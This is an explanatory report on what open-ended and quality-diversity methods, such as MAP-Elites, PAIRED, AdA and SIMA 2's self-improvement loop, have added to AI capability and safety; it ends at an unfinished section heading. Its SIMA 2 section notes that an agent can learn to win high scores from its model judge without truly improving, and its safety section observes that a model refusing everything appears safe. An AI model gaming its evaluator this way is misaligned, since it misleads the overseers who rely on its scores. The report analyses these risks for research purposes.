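# What open-ended and quality-diversity methods have added to frontier AI capabilities and to AI safety

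## What open-ended search is and how its contribution can be measured

Open-ended search is a family of AI methods designed to keep producing new things, such as training tasks, behaviours, designs or computer programs, where an ordinary search would settle on one answer and stop. The idea comes from the study of biological evolution and of artificial life, the attempt to reproduce lifelike processes in software. A closely related method, quality-diversity search, looks for many good solutions that differ from one another in chosen ways. In the 2020s researchers began to combine both with large language models, which can write the new tasks or programs.

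People who build open-ended systems defend them partly as a route to more capable AI. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that superhuman AI requires open-endedness. Developers also defend the work on safety grounds, because a search that finds new behaviours can find the inputs that make a model misbehave before an attacker does. Judging this safety defence requires estimating how much open-ended methods have added to both the capability and the safety of frontier systems. A frontier system is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, together with the software and hardware that train and run it. The defence is weak if the methods have made these systems much more capable and only slightly safer, but a good deal stronger if the capability gains are small and the safety gains real.

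### Open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which might be aircraft designs or strategies for a board game. The observer watches up to time t and then predicts a later artifact X_T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t,T), and E denotes its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

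- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty criterion because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, after which no frame is less predictable than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch brings novelty, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence fails the learnability criterion.

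Whether a process is open-ended depends on the observer. A stream of aircraft designs is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them. It isn't to a mouse, which can't learn from them, or to an alien engineer who already knows them all. It also depends on how long the observer watches. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles meets new and learnable material until their memory runs out, after which forgotten articles no longer help with later ones. Hughes and colleagues call such a process finitely open-ended. They count AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, though it did so only in Go.

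The definition doesn't specify the observer, the error measure or the time horizon, and different choices give different answers for the same system. It is therefore more useful for ruling out cases like the static and the channel-hopping television than for comparing real systems. Most systems that researchers call open-ended are so only for a limited time and within one domain.

### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

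The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in full. The user picks a score to maximise and a few features along which solutions should differ, and divides the range of each feature into bins. The bins form a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best solution so far with that combination of features, and the filled cells together make up the archive. After a batch of random solutions has started it off, the algorithm repeats four steps:

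1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the solution in it.
2. Mutate the copy, that is, change it at random (or mix it with another solution from the archive).
3. Measure the offspring's score and its features, which determine the cell it belongs to.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant scores lower, put the offspring there. Otherwise discard the offspring.

A search for fast walking robots might use height and weight as its features, with two bins for each, making four cells. The speeds below are invented.

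| Round | Parent | Offspring | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4 | 2 | 5 | empty |
| 1 | short, heavy (2) | tall, heavy, speed 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | tall, heavy (1) | tall, light, speed 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | tall, light (7) | tall, light, speed 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

In round 1 the offspring is the slowest robot yet, but the algorithm keeps it because its cell is empty. In round 2 a change to that slow robot yields a light robot faster than anything in the archive, which replaces the old occupant of its cell, with speed 5. In round 3 the offspring beats three of the four occupants but not the one in its own cell, so the algorithm discards it. A search that kept only its single fastest robot would have discarded the slow one in round 1 and lost that path to speed 7. The main argument that diversity aids search,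 as well as producing a varied collection, is that on deceptive problems the path to the best solution passes through bad ones.

MAP-Elites spends many of its trials on parents that don't lead to better solutions. Mouret and Clune report that it still often finds a better single solution than the leading alternatives, but they posted the paper as a preliminary draft and said they would redo all its experiments. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for its cells than separate searches for each cell did.

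Quality-diversity search is not automatically open-ended. A fixed grid of four cells can hold only four robots, and once each is about as fast as its build allows, the search produces nothing new.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Random changes work tolerably on a list of robot measurements, but on source code they mostly produce programs that do not run. A language model can read a program and propose a sensible edit, which is why Hughes and colleagues describe such models as general mutation operators. Replacing random changes with a language model turns MAP-Elites into evolutionary code search, in which the model rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and selected programs seed the next round. Google's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind.

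*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes such a loop, built on AlphaEvolve's design and applied to data analysis in cosmology. Each round draws a parent program from the archive, along with others for inspiration: the best program so far, recent high scorers, and structurally different neighbours from a MAP-Elites grid. A language model is given the parent's code and scores and returns a small patch or a complete rewrite. An inner routine then tunes the new program's numerical constants, because a good idea with badly chosen constants would otherwise score poorly and be discarded. Finally, the evaluator runs the program on simulated data, and the system decides whether to add it to the archive.

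The three physicists improved on the human-written starting algorithm in all three of their problems, but a comparison with that algorithm cannot show what caused the improvement. The language model may have already known a better method. Much of the gain may have come from tuning constants or from the number of attempts, and the archive may have mattered a lot or hardly at all. The loop also needs an evaluator that can score a program without human help, which limits it to problems where success is easy to measure.

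### Environment design and regret

The search can also be for problems, not only solutions. An AI agent that learns by trial and error needs environments to practise in, and designing a good range of them by hand is slow and error-prone. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies only an environment with free parameters, such as a maze whose walls can go anywhere, and an algorithm chooses the settings that suit the agent's current weaknesses.

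The hard part is deciding what to generate. Mazes with walls in random places are mostly scattered blocks that teach little. An adversary that earns reward whenever the agent fails will learn to wall off the goal, which teaches nothing at all. Dennis and colleagues chose a different target, regret: the best achievable score in an environment minus the score the agent gets. Since nobody knows the best achievable score, they estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist, training in the same environments as the agent of interest, the protagonist. For an environment with settings θ, and with U standing for the reward an agent collects,

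regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ).

Training rewards the environment generator and the antagonist for raising regret, the antagonist's average score minus the protagonist's, and rewards the protagonist for lowering it. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal. Regret is 0 in an empty room, where both agents score 1, and also when the goal is walled off and both score 0. In a winding but passable maze, the antagonist might average 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, for a regret of 0.7, so the generator learns to build such mazes. As the protagonist masters them, regret falls towards zero and the generator has to find harder ones. The result is a curriculum, a rule that decides which tasks the learner trains on next.

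A theorem supports this choice. If the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret yields a policy that does too. Random generation and worst-case adversaries don't have this guarantee. In maze experiments, agents trained with this method, PAIRED, coped better with unfamiliar hand-built mazes than agents trained with either alternative. Its weakness is that it relies on the antagonist to estimate regret. If both agents fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for proposing it.

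### Where the effect appeared

A maze agent is a long way from a commercial language model, and much of the literature on open-ended methods lives at the maze end. Claims about their contribution to frontier AI therefore need sorting by where someone saw the effect. From strongest to weakest, there are four grades:

1. **Deployed.** A developer uses the result to train or run a frontier system.
2. **Shown on a frontier model.** An experiment finds the effect on a model that was among the most capable at the time, without evidence that the developer adopted it.
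3. **Shown only on small models.** This includes agents in simulated worlds.
4. **Argued.** Someone gives reasons to expect the effect but has not measured it.

The gap between small and frontier models should be treated as a separate step because efficiency gains change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. In training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it was 26 times as efficient, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A small experiment would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scale. Small experiments also often overestimate gains. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas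 that work at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Results on small models are therefore weak evidence of how much a method will help at the frontier.

Deployment, the top grade, shows that a gain was worth having, but the gain may be small, since even half a percent can be worthwhile to a company running thousands of processors. Companies also do not announce everything they use, so a missing report of deployment is only some evidence against a large effect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 and attributed 14–18% of the differences in their benchmark performance to techniques particular to one developer. Some of that could be unreported open-ended search.

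### The counterfactual contribution

A method's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the method. This is the measure that matters, because the method credited with a real, deployed effect may have contributed little to it.

There are two common ways to estimate how much open-ended search contributes. An ablation removes one part of a system and keeps the rest, for instance by running a code search without its archive. An equal-budget baseline replaces the whole method with a simpler one that gets the same model, task information and budget. For example, an evolutionary search might make 1,000 calls to a language model and find a program 10% faster than the original. If the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same model is 8% faster, the search has added about 2 percentage points, and the model and the number of tries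 account for the rest. If the baseline had only 100 calls, we would learn very little from the comparison.

Ablations alone can overstate a component's contribution, because the designer may have tuned the rest of the system to work with it. The system then does worse without the component than one designed from the start to lack it. Equal-budget baselines avoid this problem, but the budget should include evaluator runs, any human effort spent on setup, and failed runs.

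Uncontrolled comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the contribution of an open-ended method. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient at turning compute into benchmark performance as those at the 10th. With that much variation, one good model from a lab that used an open-ended curriculum does not show whether the curriculum helped.

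Measuring the contribution also means accounting for what people would have done without open-ended search. Engineers were already looking for faster code and better training data, and they would have found some of the same improvements a little later. For those improvements, the contribution is how much sooner open-ended search found them.

### Converting an efficiency gain into days

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Call the yearly factor g, so that g = 10 means a tenth of the compute suffices a year later. A one-off gain x means that a given amount of compute now does the work of 1 + x times as much. It equals t days of ordinary progress when g^(t/365) = 1 + x, which gives

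t = 365 · ln(1 + x) / ln(g).

When the gain x is small, it nearly equals the fraction of compute saved, but halving the compute saves 50% and counts as a gain of 100%. The gain also has to refer to the whole training run. For example, if a routine takes a tenth of the run and a search cuts the routine's time by 20%, the run gets 2% shorter and x is about 0.02.

The difficulty is estimating g. Two of the newest figures are near 2.5, but neither measures quite the right thing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in October and found growth of 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.92), with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. However, his primary estimate is for inference, the compute used to run a finished model, with three training estimates as a check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and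 colleagues (2026) note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is also a factor of about 2.5 a year if spread evenly, but GPT-2 is a very small model.

Estimates from larger models tend to be higher. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. This excludes developers' private techniques. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on one capability scale by statistically linking 38 benchmarks. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays fixed. The slope was 0.168 capability units per unit of log compute. Frontier models were improving by 0.297 units a year beyond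 what their compute explained, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. Using one LLaMA family at a time gives central estimates of g from 4 to 20, with a full range of 1 to 50.

In February 2026, Epoch AI published the most recent research estimate of g itself (training compute for a fixed capability, with the later stages of training included). It puts g at about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark-linking study, reached this figure by judgement after reviewing earlier estimates that ran from 1.1 to 300 with their error bars. He acknowledges that the data are poor, because developers rarely disclose training compute and models can do better on benchmarks than in real use. *The Closing Window* (2026), an AI governance paper from August, gives a range of 3 to 60, but it draws on the same literature and adds no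 independent measurement. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the labs among the biggest unknowns in their field, and the labs could reduce this uncertainty by publishing figures.

A central value of g = 10 is therefore reasonable for training gains, provided the interval from 2 to 50 is reported with it. The table also includes 2.5 for readers who find the lower estimates more convincing.

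| One-off gain x | g = 2 | g = 2.5 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 days | 4.0 days | 1.6 days | 0.9 days |
| 5% | 26 days | 19 days | 7.7 days | 4.6 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 38 days | 15 days | 8.9 days |
| 25% | 118 days | 89 days | 35 days | 21 days |
| 100% | 365 days | 276 days | 110 days | 65 days |

A fixed gain equals fewer days of progress when the field moves faster. Across the whole interval for g, the answer varies by a factor of less than six, so a 1% gain corresponds to between about one and five days. That is precise enough to tell a trivial contribution from a large one. When gains multiply together, their equivalents in days can be added.

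Using a single g is still a simplification, because it averages over progress that comes in uneven steps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The value of t also doesn't measure how much sooner the next frontier model will appear, because frontier models improve through more compute as well as better methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. If compute also grew fourfold a year, for example, the denominator for overall progress would be ln(40) instead of ln(10), and a 1% gain would correspond to 1.0 day of progress instead of 1.6.

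The formula covers only one-off gains. A method that made research itself faster would save time every year. Raising g from 10 to 11 would fit about 380 days of progress at the old rate into each 365, saving about 15 days a year for as long as the faster rate lasted. Advocates of self-improving systems hope for this kind of effect, but demonstrating it requires evidence of a lasting change in the rate of progress, which a single faster program cannot provide.

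### Separating safety from general capability

The same grades of evidence and the same need for a counterfactual apply to safety. A method that finds attacks on a small model provides evidence of the third grade, and any attack-finding method should beat a simpler one given the same budget. Safety also has its own measurement problem, because many safety scores rise whenever models become more capable overall.

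Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They took the scores of a few dozen language models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher meant safer. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with the capabilities score. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was about as good a test of general capability as they were.

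"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting a general improvement in capabilities as a safety advance. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its safety benchmark score rise and report progress on safety. The paper treats a correlation below 40% between benchmark scores and general capabilities as low, and recommends reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark. A benchmark with a low correlation might still measure nothing that matters. The paper's correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they need recalculating for current models.

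A correlation across models also cannot show whether a particular method worked. A method could raise scores on a safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability without making the model more capable, and a general improvement could raise scores on a benchmark that correlates only weakly. Measuring one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method gives more direct evidence. Suppose that across existing models each extra unit of capability goes with 4 more points on a safety benchmark. If a method adds 10 points of safety and one unit of capability, general improvement leaves about 6 points unexplained. If it adds 4 points and one unit, general improvement explains the whole gain. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will look perfectly safe against attacks.

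Safety has no counterpart to g because there is no accepted yearly rate at which models become safer. Nobody can therefore convert a fall in successful attacks into days of safety progress and compare it with the days in the table above. Comparing the contributions to capabilities and safety has to rest on where each effect appeared, how much of it remains when measured against a fair baseline and, for safety, how much remains after subtracting the effect of general capability.

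## Adaptive agents trained in open-ended simulated worlds

Open-ended training has agents practise a vast, varied and steadily harder range of games, in the hope that they will learn more general skills than they would from a single game. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, has pursued this idea in simulated 3D worlds since 2021. Its early agents were trained from scratch, while the later ones start from Gemini, Google's family of general AI models. This work is a natural place to look for evidence of whether practice in such worlds has made frontier systems more capable.

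### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment in which software generates the landscape, places the objects and writes the goals. A goal is a logical combination of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Hide and seek can be expressed in the same way, by giving the seeker the goal of seeing the other player and the hider the goal of staying out of sight. A task combines a landscape, a game and any other players.

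The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. The training system kept adjusting the mix of tasks to the agents' current performance, and each generation of agents began by imitating the one before. Stooke and colleagues found that adjusting the tasks, instead of drawing them uniformly at random, was particularly important for learning. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that humans could solve, though this is a low bar because an agent can earn some reward by satisfying the goal for a moment. It could also play versions of capture the flag, which it had not seen in training.

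### AdA's task space and training

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) set out to build an agent that could work out an unfamiliar task within minutes, as people do. Their Adaptive Agent, AdA, plays in a version of XLand extended with production rules, which determine what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A task can hide some or all of its rules from the player, and it can include dead ends, which are rules that use up an object the player needs. In one test task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the ingredients, and the player can only find out which is which by trying them.

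Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, XLand now allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. Agents trained on tasks from a pre-generated pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games.

The training method is meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how to learn. In each training episode, AdA gets one to six trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Experimenting in the first trial and using the findings in later ones earns more reward over the episode, so training reinforces that behaviour. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and AdA holds what it learns about a new task in its memory.

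That memory is a Transformer-XL, a version of the transformer that carries stored activity forward from earlier steps. It covers the last 1,800 or so observations, or four minutes of play, enough for six of the longest trials.

Large transformers were hard to train from scratch in this setting, so Bauer and colleagues began with a smaller teacher, whose transformer had 23 million parameters. For its first four billion steps, AdA played the games itself while an extra training signal pushed its action probabilities towards the teacher's, a technique called distillation. AdA then continued without the teacher, to a total of 100 billion steps. The whole process took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips.

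### How AdA's curricula choose tasks

Most tasks in so large a pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Bauer and colleagues tested two automatic curricula against uniform random sampling. No-op filtering takes its name from a "no-op" policy, one that does nothing, and screens each task before use:

1. Draw a task at random from the pool.
2. Let AdA and the do-nothing policy each play it ten times, one trial at a time, without training on the results.
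3. Accept the task if the do-nothing policy does not score too well, AdA does not already succeed too often, AdA's scores differ enough from the do-nothing policy's, and AdA's scores vary between attempts. "Too often" means satisfying the goal for 40% of the trial or more in over five of the ten attempts.
4. Train on the task for 30 episodes, then draw another.

The alternative, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's estimated regret is high:

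1. With probability 0.2, pick a task from the archive and train on it. Tasks with high estimated regret, and those that have waited longest, are more likely to come up.
2. Otherwise, draw a new task from the pool and estimate AdA's regret on it.
3. If that estimate beats the lowest in the archive, add the new task. If the archive is full, drop the task with the lowest estimate.

PAIRED, the maze method of Dennis and colleagues, needed a second agent to estimate regret, but prioritised level replay uses AdA's own prediction errors. At each step AdA predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 10 more points, then receives 1 and predicts another 6. Its first prediction was off by 3, ignoring the discount that the real formula applies to later rewards. Large errors suggest that AdA has more to learn about the task and could do better. Bauer and colleagues average the errors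 over the last trial only, because errors in earlier trials are a normal part of exploring.

This estimate takes little compute, but it is not the same as regret. Prediction errors tend to grow as an agent earns more reward, so a task that AdA already plays well can keep a high estimate. The method also only selects existing tasks, whereas PAIRED generates new ones, so AdA's curriculum is limited to its pool of 25 billion tasks.

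### AdA and human players

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of XLand. On each test task, a player got one, two, three, five or eight trials. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the humans, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. Extra trials also raised AdA's score on more than 80% of a separate set of 1,000 computer-generated tasks.

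People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is rarely needed in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people failed, probably because the controls were awkward. Lag in the game may also have lowered the human scores.

"Human-timescale" refers only to how AdA adapts within a new task. Its training took 100 billion steps, or at least a century of play at the game's frame rate, while a human player needed only the practice tasks. AdA never trained on the 30 hand-designed test tasks, but Bauer and colleagues used scores on them to choose the best agent's training settings, which probably inflated AdA's results somewhat.

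### What each ingredient added

No-op filtering and prioritised level replay both did far better than uniform sampling, on a first attempt and after several trials. Prioritised level replay scored higher than no-op filtering, most clearly when the agent had many trials. Bauer and colleagues plot these scores instead of listing them, so the exact gaps are unknown. Relative to total compute, including the compute used to screen tasks, no-op filtering led slightly at first, then prioritised level replay overtook it. Both were more efficient than uniform sampling.

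This is close to an equal-budget baseline, so AdA is unusually good evidence that a curriculum can help. But a simple filter produced much of the improvement, and only the additional gain over the filter can be attributed to the archive and the regret estimate.

Other experiments varied the rest of the system:

| Ingredient | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Uniform sampling; no-op filtering; prioritised level replay | Both curricula far ahead of uniform sampling, replay best |
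| Memory design | Plain recurrent network; the same with attention; Transformer-XL | Attention recovered most of the gap between the plain network and Transformer-XL, which did best |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 timesteps | Longer was better, especially with many trials |
| Model size | 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters | Larger was better for the same number of steps, but not always for the same compute |
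| Task diversity | 200 million tasks; 25 billion tasks | The larger pool was better, and helped the larger model more |
| Distillation | 265-million-parameter agent with and without a teacher | Without a teacher it did worse than a 23-million-parameter agent; with one it did clearly better |

These experiments cannot show whether the curriculum mattered more than the memory or the size of the model, because they used different model sizes, task pools and training lengths. Bauer and colleagues warn against comparing results between them. They also ran each ablation with a single random seed, on the grounds that results varied little between seeds.

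The table suggests that the ingredients depend on one another. A richer task pool helped larger models more, and the largest model's performance did not justify its size without a teacher. How much the curriculum helped AdA is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it would help a system with a different architecture and a different kind of task.

AdA's gains belong to the third grade of evidence, effects shown only on small models. The single-player agent had 353 million total parameters and was trained only in XLand and tested there. Bauer and colleagues suggested that such agents might become the default starting point for useful real-world control problems. By 2025, Google DeepMind was building its general game-playing agent on a language model instead.

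### SIMA 2 and its self-improvement loop

Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues built that agent, SIMA 2, from a checkpoint of Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast model that is generally less capable than Gemini Pro (*SIMA 2*, 2025). SIMA 2 plays video games from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse commands as a person would. Most of its training data came from recordings of human play. The developers mixed in general Gemini data to preserve the model's existing abilities, and used Gemini Pro to write reasoning and dialogue for a smaller set of examples. They then trained SIMA 2 with reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly came from people.

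SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 got its language and world knowledge from Gemini and learned to act in games mainly from human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, none of which required open-ended search.

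The open-ended part comes afterwards, when SIMA 2 enters a new game and practises without further human demonstrations:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task that SIMA 2 can probably complete.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score join a store of experience, and the next version of SIMA 2 trains on that store.

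The Gemini model that sets tasks can also use the results of earlier evaluations to steer practice towards weak skills. AdA's curriculum did this with a numerical estimate of regret, whereas SIMA 2 relies on a language model to judge what the agent should try next.

Bolton and colleagues first tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. To isolate the effect of practice, they replaced the task-setting model with a fixed set of tasks from humans, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The initial agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After rounds of practice, the agents passed the success threshold on all of them, and their average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

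The jump from under 25% to 100% overstates what the experiment showed about general skill. The agents practised on the tasks used in the test, and the Gemini model that supplied the training scores also judged success. An agent can learn to get high scores from one model without improving as much at the game, even though the developers had calibrated the scores against human preferences.

In a second ASKA experiment, Gemini set the tasks as well. People then guided the resulting agent through the game, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. This result depends less on Gemini's scoring, because progress through the game is visible. Practice clearly helped SIMA 2 in ASKA, but neither experiment compared Gemini's choice of tasks with random or human-written tasks at the same budget, so it is unknown how much the open-ended choice of tasks added.

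### Training in worlds generated by Genie 3

An agent that keeps learning will eventually run out of things to learn in a single game. Google DeepMind (2024), announcing its Genie 2 model, described the shortage of rich and varied training environments as a traditional bottleneck for general agents in 3D worlds. Genie models are world models, which predict what a player will see next after each action. They can generate an explorable scene from a text description or an opening image, without anyone programming a game. *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS conference abstract on the next version, discusses training agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

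Genie 3 may offer an unlimited supply of scenes, but at its announcement it could sustain only a few minutes of interaction, as TechRepublic reported in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. That suits short navigation tasks better than a game in which building a shelter takes most of an hour.

Bolton and colleagues used Genie 3 to generate photorealistic urban scenes for practice and natural landscapes for testing. The tasks mostly involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom in the wild. Self-improvement raised SIMA 2's score on most of the natural tasks and nearly all the urban ones, where the gain was often 25 points or more on the 100-point scale. These results are better evidence of general learning than those from the fixed tasks in ASKA, because the test scenes were of a different kind from the training scenes. However, Gemini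 still assigned the scores, and the developers call the experiment preliminary.

### Which way capability flowed

SIMA 2 depends on Gemini for its starting weights, its examples of reasoning, its practice tasks and its scores, so the agent gained capability from a general model. Game training would count as a contribution to frontier AI only if it also made general models more capable.

Bolton and colleagues checked for this partly by giving SIMA 2 three standard reasoning tests. The table shows how its scores differ from those of the Gemini model without SIMA training.

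| Test | After training on recorded examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are percentages of the base model's score, so a model that scored 80 on the science test would fall to about 64. Bolton and colleagues call the losses minor, which is reasonable if the concern is that training on actions will destroy a model's other abilities, as it has in some earlier systems. But losing nearly a fifth of the science score is a poor result for anyone hoping that virtual worlds will make a general model smarter. The table does not cover the later self-improvement, and the tests would not detect gains in spatial skills. A different mixture of training data might avoid the losses.

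*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes robotics as a future application of the agent. At launch, the agent was not part of a general product but was available as a limited research preview to a small group of academics and game developers. The results therefore provide no efficiency gain for a frontier training run that could be converted into days of progress.

Google's more recent world model, introduced in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), adds sound and more advanced physics. It again draws on Google's general models, using Gemini models for steering. Google AI Ultra subscribers got access in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Better generated worlds could make better training grounds, but neither the new model nor its release is evidence that training in those worlds has improved Gemini.

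More direct evidence that this research contributes to general models comes from text-based environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained language models to simulate the software that AI agents use, including command lines, search engines and phone apps. The simulator predicts the software's response from the session history and the agent's next action. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments.

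The advantage of a simulator is that developers can control what an agent encounters. They can tell it, for example, to imitate a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. They can also have it return incomplete search results, so that the agent has to keep looking. Such changes can target an agent's weaknesses, much as unsupervised environment design does with mazes. The Qwen Team found that reinforcement learning with simulated environments produced larger gains than training in real environments alone.

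They also trained the agent itself to predict how environments respond, before teaching it to act in them. This improved its performance on seven benchmarks, including tests of programming and tool use. The benefit did reach a general language model, but it came from learning to predict recorded environments, without any open-ended search for new tasks.

The simulated training is closer to an open-ended curriculum, and it suggests that generated environments can help train language models as well as game-playing agents. But most of these experiments used a 35-billion-parameter model that activates about 3 billion parameters at a time, which is far from the frontier. Showing that the benefit extends to frontier models would require a similar gain in one of the most capable models, compared with a version trained in real environments on the same budget.

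## Choosing training tasks for language models by difficulty

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, training them on questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each question several times, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As with AdA, many tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. The problem is easier to analyse here because every attempt is either right or wrong.

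### Why some questions teach nothing

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, handles each question in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is that answer's advantage.
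4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers, even though generating them took compute.

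Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p. Eight independent attempts are all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% at p = 0.9 and less than 1% at p = 0.5.

Success rates also affect the size of the advantages. With enough attempts, the group's average is close to p, so a right answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The average squared advantage is therefore

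p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This quantity is the question's learnability, which is also the variance of the reward. It is zero when the model always or never succeeds and highest when it succeeds half the time.

| Success rate p | Chance that all eight attempts agree | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 0.01 |
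| 1 or 0 | 100% | 0 |

### LILO's theorem

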